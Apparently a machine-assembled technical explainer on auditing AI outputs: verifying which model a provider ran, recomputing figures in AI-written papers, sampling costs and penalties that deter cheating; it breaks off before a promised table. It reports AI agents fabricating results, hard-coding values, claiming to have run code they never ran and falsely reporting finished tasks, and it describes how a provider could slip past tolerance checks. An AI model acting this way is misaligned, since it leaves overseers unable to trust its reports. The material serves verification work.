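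Comparing smaller pieces of the computation allows a narrower tolerance. In the proof system Song describes, the check runs each piece on the same inputs the provider's model used, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. Each type of operation has its own tolerance. Song tested 1.85 million pieces of honest computation from five models without a false alarm. This is much stronger evidence than a few thousand answers, although pieces from the same model may share errors.

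Even this tolerance leaves room to cheat. Attention gives some earlier tokens so little weight that skipping them changes the result no more than rounding does. From tests on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Song estimated that if the check covered only the attention outputs, a provider who knew which tokens to skip could save 12% to 15% of the computation on texts of about 4,000 tokens. The estimate rose to 34% to 55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more number for each attention step roughly halved the saving.

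### Comparing meaning instead of numbers

Some producers can't supply a seed, logits or activations. An AI workflow that combines several model calls with searches and other tools may also word its answer differently each time, so an auditor might check only whether the rerun's answer means the same thing as the original. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, Alimoğlu (2026) tested this approach on a small workflow in which a Claude model answered general-knowledge questions.

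The auditor reran the question and measured the distance between the two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. Alimoğlu set the tolerance at 0.608, which best separated repeated answers to one question from answers to different questions. On new questions, this tolerance accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs and rejected 104 of 105 mismatched ones.

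A dishonest producer would submit an answer to the question asked, not to a different one. When Alimoğlu had the model write confident wrong answers to the right question, the check caught only 3 of 29, about 10%. When the check reran each question five times and used the median distance, it caught 2 of 29.

The embedding mainly measures a text's topic, and a wrong answer usually has the same topic as the right one. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two American Civil War battles, yet its distance from the correct answer was only 0.115, while honest reruns were typically 0.088 apart. More reruns give a more precise estimate of the distance between the false answer and the model's usual answers, but if that distance is well inside the tolerance, the added precision only makes the check more likely to accept the false answer.

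Auditing more answers, rather than rerunning each one more often, could in principle expose a cheat because the check catches some bad answers, but false alarms make the cheat harder to distinguish from an honest producer. Suppose about 2% of honest answers fail the check, 10% of a cheat's answers are bad, and the check catches 10% of those. It would then flag roughly 3% of the cheat's answers and 2% of an honest producer's. Telling the two apart would take thousands of audits.

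Alimoğlu got better results by setting a separate tolerance for each question, based on how much the five reruns differed from one another. An answer passed only if its median distance from the reruns was no more than one standard deviation above the average distance between reruns. This caught 19 of the 29 wrong answers and rejected none of the 15 honest ones. The best single tolerance that rejected no honest answers was 0.437, which caught nine wrong ones, and Alimoğlu could identify it only by knowing which answers were wrong.

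The new rule caught 11 of 15 answers from an attacker who knew the rule and tried to stay within the tolerance. The attacker had to guess the tolerance because it depended on reruns done after the answer was fixed. When the attacker could skip questions where the model's answers hardly varied, the rule caught only 6 of 10. The rule still accepted the answer about the two battles.

Fifteen honest answers are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The rule rejected none of them when the auditor used five reruns, but the true rate could still be as high as 18%. When the auditor used three reruns, the rule rejected 3 of the 15.

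## Recomputing the figures and code in AI-written work

When an AI agent writes a report or a research paper, the auditor can often rerun the calculations behind its figures instead of rerunning the model. This avoids most of the problems with batch sizes, chips and secret weights.

The tolerance is also simpler, because it depends only on how many decimals the report prints. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) requires the recomputed value to lie within half a unit of the last printed digit, or ½ × 10^−d for a figure with d decimals. A reported accuracy of 70.4% therefore matches any value from 70.35% to 70.45%. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gave a sales total as 720.591 when the monthly values added up to 720.587, an error few readers would have noticed. The tolerance for three decimals is 0.0005, so the figure fails.

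### Sorting the claims

Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to separate the claims a program can recompute from those it can't.

| Where the claim comes from | Examples | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation on data the auditor has | Totals, test statistics, benchmark scores | Recompute it |
| Another document | References, quotations, figures from other papers | Find and read the source |
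| The writer's interpretation | "The price rise caused the fall in sales" | Ask someone who knows the subject |

References need checking because they can be invented. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports on a team that found over 4,000 invented references. A program can check whether a reference exists, but someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

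One sentence can contain several claims. Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, imagine an agent that reports a score of 58.1 on a mathematics test, 5.8 points above an older method's 52.3. Rerunning the new method takes about 40 minutes on a graphics chip and gives 58.1 again, and the subtraction is correct. But the older method's score comes from a different version of the test, so the comparison is invalid. An auditor could find this in about three seconds by comparing the two settings files, so it helps to split the sentence into separate claims and start with the quickest checks.

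### Rerunning the script or recomputing from the data

The auditor can rerun the agent's script, or write a new calculation from the raw data and the description in the report, without looking at the script. Only the new calculation can expose a mistake in the script.

Yang and colleagues found such a mistake in an agent's analysis of how well a model fitted each segment of a dataset. The script divided each segment's errors by the number of data points in the whole dataset instead of the number in the segment. If a segment has 50 of the 200 points and its squared errors add up to 450, the root-mean-square error is √(450/50), or 3, but dividing by 200 gives 1.5. The script finished without an error message, and a rerun would give 1.5 again and match the report.

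Rerunning code can reproduce a result that nobody measured. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) describes a paper that reported a success rate of 85.5%. The paper's script started from a fixed rate of 0.85 and added random noise. Anyone who reran it with the same seed would get the same figure.

Nguyen and Bagci measured how many errors rerunning code finds. AI agents revised papers based on ten real research projects, and the researchers sampled 300 of the numbers the agents had added or changed. For each number, the model that wrote the paper supplied a "recipe", a few lines of code that compute it from the raw data. People recomputed 122 of the numbers by hand and found 16 errors. Rerunning the recipes exposed 14 of these, including a result printed as 48 percentage points that should have been 24. In the other two cases, the recipe computed a slightly different quantity from the one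 in the text. One of these recipes counted 14 data series, of which only 12 were distinct.

This result probably overstates how well the method works. The model wrote the recipes after the text, so it had a second chance to get each calculation right, an advantage that an auditor who reruns the original script doesn't have. The check also flagged 24 of 193 numbers that two AI auditors had both judged correct, a false-alarm rate of 12%.

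An auditor who reads the script first may repeat its mistake. Nguyen and Bagci had an AI auditor repeat an earlier audit without access to the recipes, and it disagreed with the earlier audit about 17 of the 40 reported errors. In about ten of these, the earlier auditor had followed a recipe that computed the wrong quantity. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) guards against this when AI agents reproduce the results of social-science papers. The agents get the data and a description of the methods, but they are not allowed to look at the original code or results. The paper also checks for results that an agent typed in without computing them.

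Some researchers use both methods on their own work. For *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), one script regenerates every file and compares it with the original, and a second, independently written calculation checks the numbers from the four original runs. Once written, such a calculation can be quick to run. The one published with *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) recomputes every number in the paper from the raw files in about five seconds. Outsiders can't yet repeat the experiments because the source code of the system tested isn't public, but they can check the figures.

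When an independent calculation disagrees with the report, the auditor may be wrong. In another of Nguyen and Bagci's tests, an AI auditor's objections led the writing agent to change 14 numbers that their recipes supported. Thirteen of the changes came from one dispute about which models to count. The auditor should therefore find out how the producer defined a figure before calling it wrong.

Searching the agent's files for a reported number is quicker than recomputing it, but it is a poor test. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from 18 AI-written papers by hand and found 53 that the right source did not support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper gave an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, which matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Searching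 for the number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues got better results by also comparing the words around each number with the labels in the files. Of the 85 claims this method accepted, 78 were right. But it accepted only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also right. Failure to trace a number is therefore weak evidence of an error.

| What went wrong | Does searching the files expose it? | Does rerunning the script? | Does recomputing from raw data? |
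|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mistyped the script's result | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| The agent copied a number from the wrong run | No | Only if the script reads the right run | Yes |
| The script divides by the wrong count | No | No | Yes |
| The script contains a typed-in result | No | No | Yes |
| The raw data are wrong | No | No | No |

### How often the figures fail

The largest of these studies is *FABSCORE*, in which an AI coding agent reads the code behind each numerical result in a paper and runs the code where necessary. Chen and colleagues applied this to 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers. The agent confirmed half of the claims and could not settle 28.8%, because code was missing or the evidence was insufficient. It classed the remaining 21.2% as fabricated.

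"Fabricated" here covers any mismatch between the paper and its code, data or results, including unintentional bugs. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications the agent flagged in a sample of 30 papers. They did not look for fabrications the agent missed, so the true rate could be higher.

In 1,174 of the 1,479 fabrications, the code did not carry out the experiment the paper described. In 45% of those, simulated or typed-in values replaced part of the experiment, so rerunning the code and getting the same numbers would prove little. In another 206, the agent misreported its results. Of these, 86% contradicted existing logs or result files, so an auditor could have found them by reading the files.

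The overall rate is a poor estimate for any particular agent, because rates ranged from 0.4% of claims for the newest system, released in 2026, to 53.6% for one from 2025. Nguyen and Bagci tested more recent models, which worked from genuine results, and found that about 4% of the numbers the models added were wrong.

Chen and colleagues' method found 1,027 fabrications in 38 papers from a 2025 conference for AI-written research. The conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of them and missed the other 86%. Most of the reviews that raised a concern cited a contradiction within the paper, and only 4% cited a difference between the code and the text.

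AI reviewers do better when a wrong number contradicts something else in the paper. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 papers so that they conflicted with the rest of the text, and over 90% of AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values. Yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100, so a high review score is weak evidence that the figures are right.

An agent may also claim to have run a program when it has not. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 436 problems in atmospheric science. In the main test, the models had to submit code, and the researchers' system ran it. The researchers also searched the models' answers for claims of calculations that never took place, and two experts confirmed ten cases. Eight came from versions of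 ClimateGPT, a climate science model, and two from a fairly small Qwen model. None came from the leading models, but the researchers searched only the wording of the answers and could have missed some cases.

An auditor can expose this kind of invention by asking for the program and running it, but that doesn't show whether the program uses the method the agent named. One of Ran and colleagues' problems, about the spread of pollution from a chimney, required a set of coefficients known as Turner's. GPT-5.5 said it had used them but calculated with a different set. A rerun would produce the same answer, so the auditor also has to compare the code with the description.

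### Checks cheap enough for every output

Some checks are fast enough for the producer to run on everything. In *VeriLoop*, a program checks within milliseconds whether a report's figures appear in the logs with the right sign, and whether the scripts contain typed-in results or made-up data. Yang and colleagues tested it on 16 folders of agents' work. It blocked five of the seven defective folders, but also two of the nine sound ones.

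One of the program's five catches was luck. That folder contained the wrong sales total, but the program also flagged figures that the agent had converted into other units, and it still blocked the folder after the researchers corrected the total. The program missed a conclusion that the numbers didn't support and the script that divided by the wrong sample size. Codex, an AI auditor, read the same files and caught all seven defects. Claude Sonnet, another AI auditor, missed the sample-size mistake in all six attempts.

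Seven defective cases are too few to establish a detection rate. Catching five of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 92%, and even that range assumes the cases are typical. The researchers planted five of the seven defects and finalised the program's rules after seeing all 16 folders. They then tried the program on 21 new tasks, but none of the 18 finished reports contained the kind of defect the tasks were meant to provoke, so the test could measure only false alarms. These affected 2 of 289 numbers.

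*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) automatically checks an agent's claim that it has finished a task. The system turns the goal into a series of steps, each with a test that a computer can run, and the agent can't report success until every test has passed. Before work starts, a 61-line script checks that the tests cover the files and requirements named in the goal. The script takes milliseconds and needs no AI model, though an AI judge also reviews the plans that pass.

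Deng compared Goal-Autopilot with two other systems on 70 coding tasks, with 1,050 runs per system. Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95% of runs. The rate was 8.10% for Reflexion, in which the agent reflects on its mistakes and tries again, and 25.05% for StateFlow, which also works in steps but doesn't require the tests to pass.

Much of this drop came from Goal-Autopilot attempting less. It stopped without claiming success in 928 runs, usually because the plan had failed the initial check and the agent never started. It solved none of the 50 real software problems among the tasks in 750 runs. Someone who receives a report of success needs to know how often such reports are false. By Deng's counts, about one in ten of Goal-Autopilot's success reports were false, compared with nearly half for each of the other systems. That is still a large improvement, but it is about fourfold,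 compared with 26-fold over StateFlow when measured per run.

A check also has to run automatically. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 wrong numbers in 24 papers and had an agent revise them. When the recipes ran after every edit, none of the errors remained. When the agent could choose whether to run them, about three errors per paper remained, almost as many as with no check. All the planted errors were in numbers with correct recipes, so the test did not cover faulty recipes. Rechecking time was measured on eight papers with between 21 and 194 numbers each. A full recheck took about a second or less for six of them and 80 seconds for the slowest.

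### Auditing a report with 40 figures

Suppose an agent writes a sales report with 40 figures, all calculated from a data file that the auditor also has. The agent commits to the report, the scripts and the data. The auditor then draws five figures at random and recomputes them from the raw data. With so few figures, the exact formula is the right one. If f of the 40 are wrong and the auditor recognises every wrong figure drawn, then

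detection probability = 1 − C(40 − f, 5) / C(40, 5)

| Wrong figures in the report | Chance that the auditor finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 23.7% |
| 4 | 42.7% |
| 8 | 69.4% |
| 18 | 96.0% |

If all five recomputed figures match, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than 18 of the figures are wrong. If only one figure were wrong, the auditor would have to recompute 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

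The auditor can do better by rerunning the agent's scripts for all 40 figures, which may take only seconds, and saving the five independent recomputations for mistakes that a rerun can't expose. Suppose the agent mistyped three figures and a script used the wrong sample size for a fourth. The reruns will expose all three typing errors, and the five recomputations have a 12.5% chance of including the fourth figure.

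If the faulty script produced eight figures instead of one, that chance rises to 69%. An auditor who knows which script produced each figure can do better by recomputing one figure from each script. If the report's main conclusion depends on a single figure, the auditor should always recompute that figure, because a random draw of five would leave it out seven times in eight.

If everything matches, the auditor knows that all 40 figures agree with the scripts and that five of them follow from the data by the calculation described. The scripts behind the other 35 could still contain mistakes, and five recomputations would cover a smaller share of a longer report. The audit also does not test whether the data are genuine, the references exist or the conclusions follow.

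*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a case in which recomputing every number in the tables would not have caught the errors. Anthropic's Fable 5, which was helping the author prepare the paper, presented correct tables from the result files but made three unsupported claims about the study, including a wrong account of what one script was for. The author noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents.

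## What an audit costs as the volume of output grows

To find out whether 1% of outputs are bad, an auditor needs about 300 reruns, whether the producer makes a million outputs a day or ten million. But the auditor can draw a random sample only from a record of all the outputs, and the producer pays for that record on every one of them. The daily cost of an audit is

total cost = V × (cost of recording one output) + n × (cost of checking one output)

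where V is the number of outputs that day and n is the sample size. Recording costs ten times as much when output grows tenfold. Checking costs the same as before, as long as n stays the same.

### What the producer pays on every output

Storing and hashing a prompt and its answer takes little computing. Making the answer reproducible can take much more, because batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, including those that nobody audits. The smallest slowdown that Xin and colleagues measured for their system, Detent, was 4%. At ten million answers a day, that takes roughly as much computing as generating 400,000 extra answers, far more than rerunning a sample of 300.

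An auditor who accepts approximate reruns avoids this overhead. Guo and colleagues used this approach in IMMACULATE. In their tests, the extra record-keeping reduced the number of requests a server could handle by 0.3% for Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-32B, 0.9% for Qwen3-30B and 1.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

By one estimate, the provider needs to store only about a kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models. It can record only which 20 or so possible tokens scored highest, instead of the logits for all 100,000 or more. If answers average 500 tokens, a million answers take up 500 gigabytes and ten million take up 5 terabytes. The provider doesn't have to keep this data for long, because the auditor asks for proof as soon as the answer arrives. If the auditor instead draws the sample at the end of a month, the provider has to store the whole month's data.

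### What 3,000 checks add

In tests, each IMMACULATE check reran the answer at full precision inside a protected part of a CPU, which took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer on GPUs. Guo and colleagues call the total overhead negligible, but they assume that the auditor checks fewer than one request in 100,000. At their rate of 3,000 checks a day, the provider would have to handle more than 300 million requests a day for that assumption to hold.

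The table gives the cost at smaller volumes too, taking the computing time for one ordinary answer as the unit:

| Model | Answers a day | Recording | 3,000 checks | Total, as a share of the day's ordinary computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 million | 3,000 | 1.2 million | 120% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10 million | 30,000 | 1.2 million | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 300 million | 900,000 | 1.2 million | 0.7% |
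| Qwen3-30B | 1 million | 9,000 | 2.7 million | 271% |
| Qwen3-30B | 10 million | 90,000 | 2.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B | 300 million | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | 1.8% |

At a million answers a day, the audit takes more computing time than the service itself. The audit's computing time doesn't grow with the number of answers, so it is small relative to the service's only when the service is very large.

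These percentages probably overstate the cost in money, since an hour on an ordinary processor is usually cheaper than an hour on the graphics chips that produced the answers. The auditor may also need far fewer checks. The figure of 3,000 allows for a check that catches only 1% of bad answers. If the only worry is that the provider has replaced Llama 3 70B with the 8B model, about 70 checks are enough. They take as much time as 28,000 ordinary answers, which is 2.8% of the day's computing at a million answers and 0.3% at ten million.

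### Paying to check everything

Rerunning every answer in full would double the computing needed at any volume. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking a finished answer in one pass is three to five times as fast as generating it, so checking every answer this way would add only 20% to 33%. The auditor would also find single bad answers that a sample would almost certainly miss.

Checking everything costs the most when people have to do it. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on six document tasks of the kind that regulated financial firms do every day, such as reconciling account balances and screening names against a list. Ahuja then worked out how much of the output a person would have to review to leave no more than 1% of the items wrong:

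| What the tool provided | Share that a person had to review |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 100% |
| Answers with sources and a stated confidence | 49% |
| The same, after the tool had checked its own work | 44% |

A reviewer needs the tool's stated confidence to decide which items to skip. The reviewer can then start with the least certain items and stop at a cutoff. Ahuja set the cutoff on half the cases and tested it on the other half. Too many errors remained in 3 of 20 combinations when the tool stated its confidence, and in 4 of 20 when it also checked its own work. Ahuja describes the self-checking tool as the only one that exceeded the error limit, but a difference of one combination is too small to support that. Self-checking also took 2.3 times as long as giving answers only.

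The reduction in review depends on whether the tools' stated confidence predicts which answers are right. When the tools summarised real financial filings, their confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even if people had to review only 49% of outputs, that would be 490,000 of a million, or 4.9 million of ten million. The workload grows with volume because the reviewer is trying to find and correct individual errors. A reviewer who only wanted to estimate the share of failures could check a random sample of 300 outputs at either volume.

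### Trusted hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what they ran, so a provider could attach such a statement to every answer. Guo and colleagues report an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100. That is equivalent to producing 200,000 extra answers a day for a provider that produces a million, and two million extra for one that produces ten million.

This cost grows with volume, but for a smaller service it is lower than that of IMMACULATE's 3,000 daily checks. The sampled audit takes less computing time only above about 6 million answers a day for Llama 3 70B and 14 million for Qwen3-30B.

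Trusted hardware works only on certain Nvidia chips, and Guo and colleagues expect that providers using chips from Google, Amazon or Huawei would need a costly redesign. Song adds that customers have to trust the chip maker's secret keys and software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from signals such as its power use. IMMACULATE still requires some of this trust, because the tested version also ran its checks on trusted hardware, though on an ordinary processor.

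### Cryptographic proof

A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic released in November 2026, does this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could show customers that a routing service hasn't secretly substituted another model, and could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development.

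The provider first commits to the model's weights. This takes about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. For each request, the provider then computes a proof of about 19 megabytes, which the customer can check in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

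With FlashProve, one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second when it proves 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. Razzaq reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) that a single request is proved at only 17 tokens a second and that no request can be longer than 1,024 tokens. Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) that before FlashProve, the only system that had proved output from Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

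Proving an answer takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Song describes the baseline as the time the model takes to read a text in one pass. Generating the text takes longer, so the multiple would be lower if a provider compared proving time with generation time.

If every request has 1,024 tokens, proving a million requests a day would take about 108 H100s running continuously and produce 19 terabytes of proofs. Proving ten million a day would take about 1,080 H100s. If the auditor asked for proofs of only 300 requests, chosen at random after the provider had committed to its answers, one H100 could produce them in about 47 minutes at either volume.

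FlashProve also requires manual work that doesn't depend on the volume of output. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's security. But Pogorelec reports that the company does not promise that the paper, the proofs and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. Constantin quotes Anthropic as calling the work "intermediate progress".

FlashProve also works with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while commercial services use ordinary rounded arithmetic. Song points out that the two versions can choose different tokens, particularly in long texts. When they do, an honest provider would be unable to prove its own answer.

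### Sampling inside each proof

Song designed FlashProve-Next to avoid that problem for companies that keep their models secret. The service runs as usual and records the numbers that pass between parts of the computation. Afterwards, a separate program proves that a random sample of those parts is correct within rounding tolerance. The proof does not reveal the weights, the company's hidden instructions or the model's private reasoning.

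The number of samples depends on how much bad computation the proof has to catch:

| Share of bad computation to catch | Samples per answer | Cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the default) | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

If half the computation is bad, five random checks would find a fault 97% of the time. Song needs many more because the provider computes the draw from its own commitments and can privately retry until the draw misses the faults. The design allows for 2^64 attempts, about 18 quintillion, and keeps the chance that any of them succeeds below one in a trillion (2^−40). Each attempt must therefore have a chance of success below 2^−104. With half the computation bad, that takes at least 104 samples, and Song uses 105 in each of three groups. If the random seed comes from outside, 153 samples are enough, although that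 version also allows a higher risk of about one in a million.

At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass the audit. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, change most or all of the computation. A provider that mixed two models within each answer would have to keep both loaded.

In Song's test on a very small model with 0.6 billion weights, a proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. Sampling inside an answer reduces the computation for each proof, but a provider that proves every answer still needs ten times as much computation for ten times the volume. To keep the total constant as volume grows, the auditor has to sample the answers as well.

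The next table compares the methods that have an available cost measured in ordinary answers. For sampling methods other than IMMACULATE, it leaves out the cost of recording.

| Method | One million answers a day | Ten million answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun 300 answers | 300 | 300 |
| Prove 300 answers with FlashProve | 21,000–29,000 | 21,000–29,000 |
| Make 3,000 IMMACULATE checks | 1.2–2.7 million | 1.2–2.8 million |
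| Run every answer on trusted hardware | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Rerun every answer | 1 million | 10 million |
| Prove every answer with FlashProve | 70–95 million | 700–950 million |

### When a fixed sample is enough

The cost of checking stays flat only if the auditor cares about the share of outputs that are bad, not the number. To see why, suppose that a report contains n claims, of which f are wrong, and the auditor checks b of them at random. (Here n is the total number of claims, and b is the sample size.) Each check has a chance of about f/n of finding an error, so the chance q of missing all of them is

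q ≈ (1 − f/n)^b ≈ e^(−bf/n)

Taking logarithms gives the number of checks needed for an accepted value of q:

b ≈ (n/f) ln(1/q)

If errors grow in proportion to the number of claims, n/f stays the same and so does b. If the number of errors is fixed, b has to grow in proportion to n.

The same formula applies to a provider's answers. If 100 out of a million answers are bad, an auditor needs about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the service grows to ten million answers and the number of bad ones grows to 1,000, 30,000 checks are still enough. If the number of bad answers stays at 100, the auditor needs about 300,000 checks.

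Whether the number of failures grows with the volume of output depends on their cause. A provider that uses a cheaper model to save money will probably use it for more requests as traffic grows, and a bug that affects one request in a hundred will also cause more failures. Someone who tampers with one customer's answers may have no reason to tamper with more of them just because the service has grown.

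Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how confident a reader can be in an AI-written report after it passes a partial check. In their main example, the reader starts with even odds that the report is free of errors or contains exactly two. A report without errors always passes, and one with errors passes with probability q. After a pass, the probability that the report has no errors is therefore

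0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

To be 80% confident, the reader needs q to be no more than 25%. That takes 5 checks for a report with 10 claims and 40 checks for one with 80. For 90% confidence, the shorter report needs 7 checks and the longer one needs 53. These numbers come from the exact formula for drawing without replacement. The approximate formula gives 55 checks instead of 40 for the longer report, because it doesn't account for each check leaving fewer claims where the errors could be.

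The confidence a reader needs depends on the stakes. If relying on a bad report would lose nine times as much as relying on a good one would gain, Bańka and Chudziak's rule requires 90% confidence. The reader of an 80-claim report then has to check 53 claims.

A test of the formulas used artificial reports assembled from claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. With five checks per report and two errors in each bad report, increasing the length from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of bad reports that passed from 22% to 88%. Confidence that a passing report was good fell from 82% to 53%, barely above the 50% assumed before checking. When a fifth of the claims in each bad report were wrong, whatever its length, that confidence fell only from 82% to 76%, and the formula gives a lower limit of 75% for reports of any length. Because the test used known labels and a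 perfect checker, it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how errors occur in real AI reports.

Bańka and Chudziak advise organisations to make more checks as the number of claims grows, or to limit the length of AI outputs. Limiting length reduces the number of checks only if the AI makes fewer claims in total. If auditors check half the claims, eight reports of ten claims each take 40 checks, the same as one report of 80 claims.

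### One sample for each customer, version or period

A sample drawn from a provider's whole output supports conclusions only about that output as a whole. Suppose a provider has 20 customers who send equal numbers of requests, and the auditor draws 299 answers, enough for a 95% chance of including a bad one if 1% of all answers are bad. About 15 of the 299 will belong to any one customer. If 1% of that customer's answers are bad and everyone else's are fine, the sample has only a 14% chance of including a bad one.

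To give each customer the same 95% assurance, the auditor has to draw 299 answers for each, or 5,980 altogether. A uniform sample across all customers would need about as many draws, because the one customer's bad answers make up only 0.05% of the total, and detecting that share takes 5,990 draws.

Each further division multiplies the sample again. If every customer uses two versions of the model and wants assurance for each version every day, the auditor has 40 groups a day, or 1,200 in a 30-day month, and needs 358,800 checks instead of 299. This may be practical if each rerun takes little computing time. With IMMACULATE's checks, separate daily assurance for each of the 20 customers would take 60,000 checks, even without the split by version. For Llama 3 70B, those checks would use as much computing time as 24 million ordinary answers.

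A new model version also requires extra work. Under Guo and colleagues' scheme, the provider has to run a large set of test prompts (they used 600) through both the new model and the cheaper version that the auditor wants to rule out, so that the auditor can set the tolerance. Under FlashProve, the provider has to make a new commitment to the weights.

The auditor can run fewer checks by reporting less often. A monthly sample of 299 needs about ten checks a day, but if 1% of answers are bad on a single day, those ten checks have less than a 10% chance of finding one. The auditor can also treat customers as one group if the same servers handle all their requests with the same settings. Grouping them this way works for detecting a fault in those servers, but not for detecting a provider that deliberately gives some customers a cheaper model.

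The number of checks an auditor needs therefore depends on how the service grows. If 20 customers each send ten times as many requests, 5,980 checks still give every customer the same assurance about the share of bad answers. If the service instead grows from 20 customers to 200, the auditor needs 59,800 checks to give each customer that assurance.

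## What a failed check triggers and whether it deters cheating

When a check fails, the auditor has to find out what went wrong and which other outputs the problem affects. Whether the threat of an audit can deter cheating depends on what the producer stands to lose from a failed check.

### From a mismatch to a withdrawal

After a failed check, the auditor first repeats it, preferably on another machine of the same type, because a faulty machine may fail again. Alves and colleagues got inconsistent results while testing their EigenAI service. They traced the problem to faulty memory and fixed it by turning on error correction. The auditor should log the original mismatch even if the repeat passes. Otherwise, an auditor could rerun an output until it matched.

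Suppose an auditor checks 300 answers drawn at random from a day's million, and a repeat of the check confirms that one is bad. The 95% confidence interval for the number of bad answers that day is then about 80 to 18,000. A larger random sample narrows that range. Because faults often cluster, the auditor can also check extra answers from the same server, model version and hour, but should leave these out of the estimate for the whole day.

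The auditor traces the cause by changing one condition at a time until the rerun reproduces the recorded answer. If an old chat template reproduces it, the producer probably missed an update. If a smaller model does, the producer probably substituted that model. Verde, a system described by Wang and colleagues, handles disputes about a single computation by recomputing only the operations on which two runs disagree.

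The cause of a failed check determines which outputs to recheck or withdraw. If a misconfigured server answered 8,000 requests, the auditor can rerun them all, which is as much work as 27 days of ordinary audits. Without a known cause, nobody can tell which outputs are safe, so the producer may have to recheck or withdraw the whole day's work.

### Holding outputs until the audit is done

Thousands of bad answers can go out before an auditor with a low sampling rate checks one. Finding the fault prevents further bad answers, and the producer can correct the earlier ones, but a correction doesn't reverse a trade or a payment. Alves and colleagues consider verification most valuable for irreversible actions like these, and for rulings between parties who distrust each other, such as decisions on insurance claims. EigenAI treats each result as tentative for a fixed period, during which anyone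 can dispute it.

A producer could also hold each day's answers until the audit is finished. If 1% of a million answers are bad, 300 checks will probably find a bad one before any are released, but if only ten are bad, the chance of finding one is 0.3%. If a single output could do serious and lasting damage, the producer should therefore hold it until the auditor has checked it.

In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) argue that users don't need to wait for a check to finish, because the penalties leave a rational producer no reason to cheat. This argument applies only to deliberate cheating, since a server with a bug will send out wrong answers whatever the penalty.

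### When cheating stops paying

The idea that occasional checks can deter cheating comes from the theory of inspection games, in which one side could gain by breaking a rule and the other can make only a limited number of checks. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the theory to studies of arms control in the 1960s.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses ticket inspections on Munich's public transport as an example. A fare dodger pays, on average, the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. If the fare were €2 and the fine €40, dodging would cost more than buying a ticket once inspectors checked more than 5% of passengers. Munich's actual figures roughly met this condition, yet the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. One reason Avenhaus gives is that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time,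 so the checks were not random.

The same calculation applies to AI outputs. Suppose a false output gains the producer g and costs it F if the auditor samples it. At a sampling rate r, the producer's average profit from that output is g − rF, so cheating doesn't pay once

rF > g

With 300 audits per million outputs, the audit rate r is 0.0003, and the fine F must exceed about 3,300 times g, the producer's gain from a false answer. If a cheaper model saves the producer a tenth of a cent per answer, a fine of $3.34 for each false answer found is enough. If a false answer lets the producer steal $1,000, the fine has to exceed $3.3 million.

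An imperfect check raises the required penalty. If d and a are the check's detection and false-alarm rates, and every flag leads to the same fine, the condition becomes

r(d − a)F > g

False alarms weaken deterrence because an honest producer also expects to pay some fines, so it has less to lose by cheating. With a detection rate d of 50% and a false-alarm rate a of 1%, the fine F must exceed about 6,800 times the gain g from cheating to deter it.

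If the auditor keeps the sample at 300 while output grows to ten million, r falls to 0.00003 and the required multiple rises to about 33,000. The chance of catching a producer that cheats on a fixed share of outputs stays the same, but the producer gains ten times as much from cheating. The table shows this for a producer that pays a single penalty if the auditor finds any false answers, however many there are:

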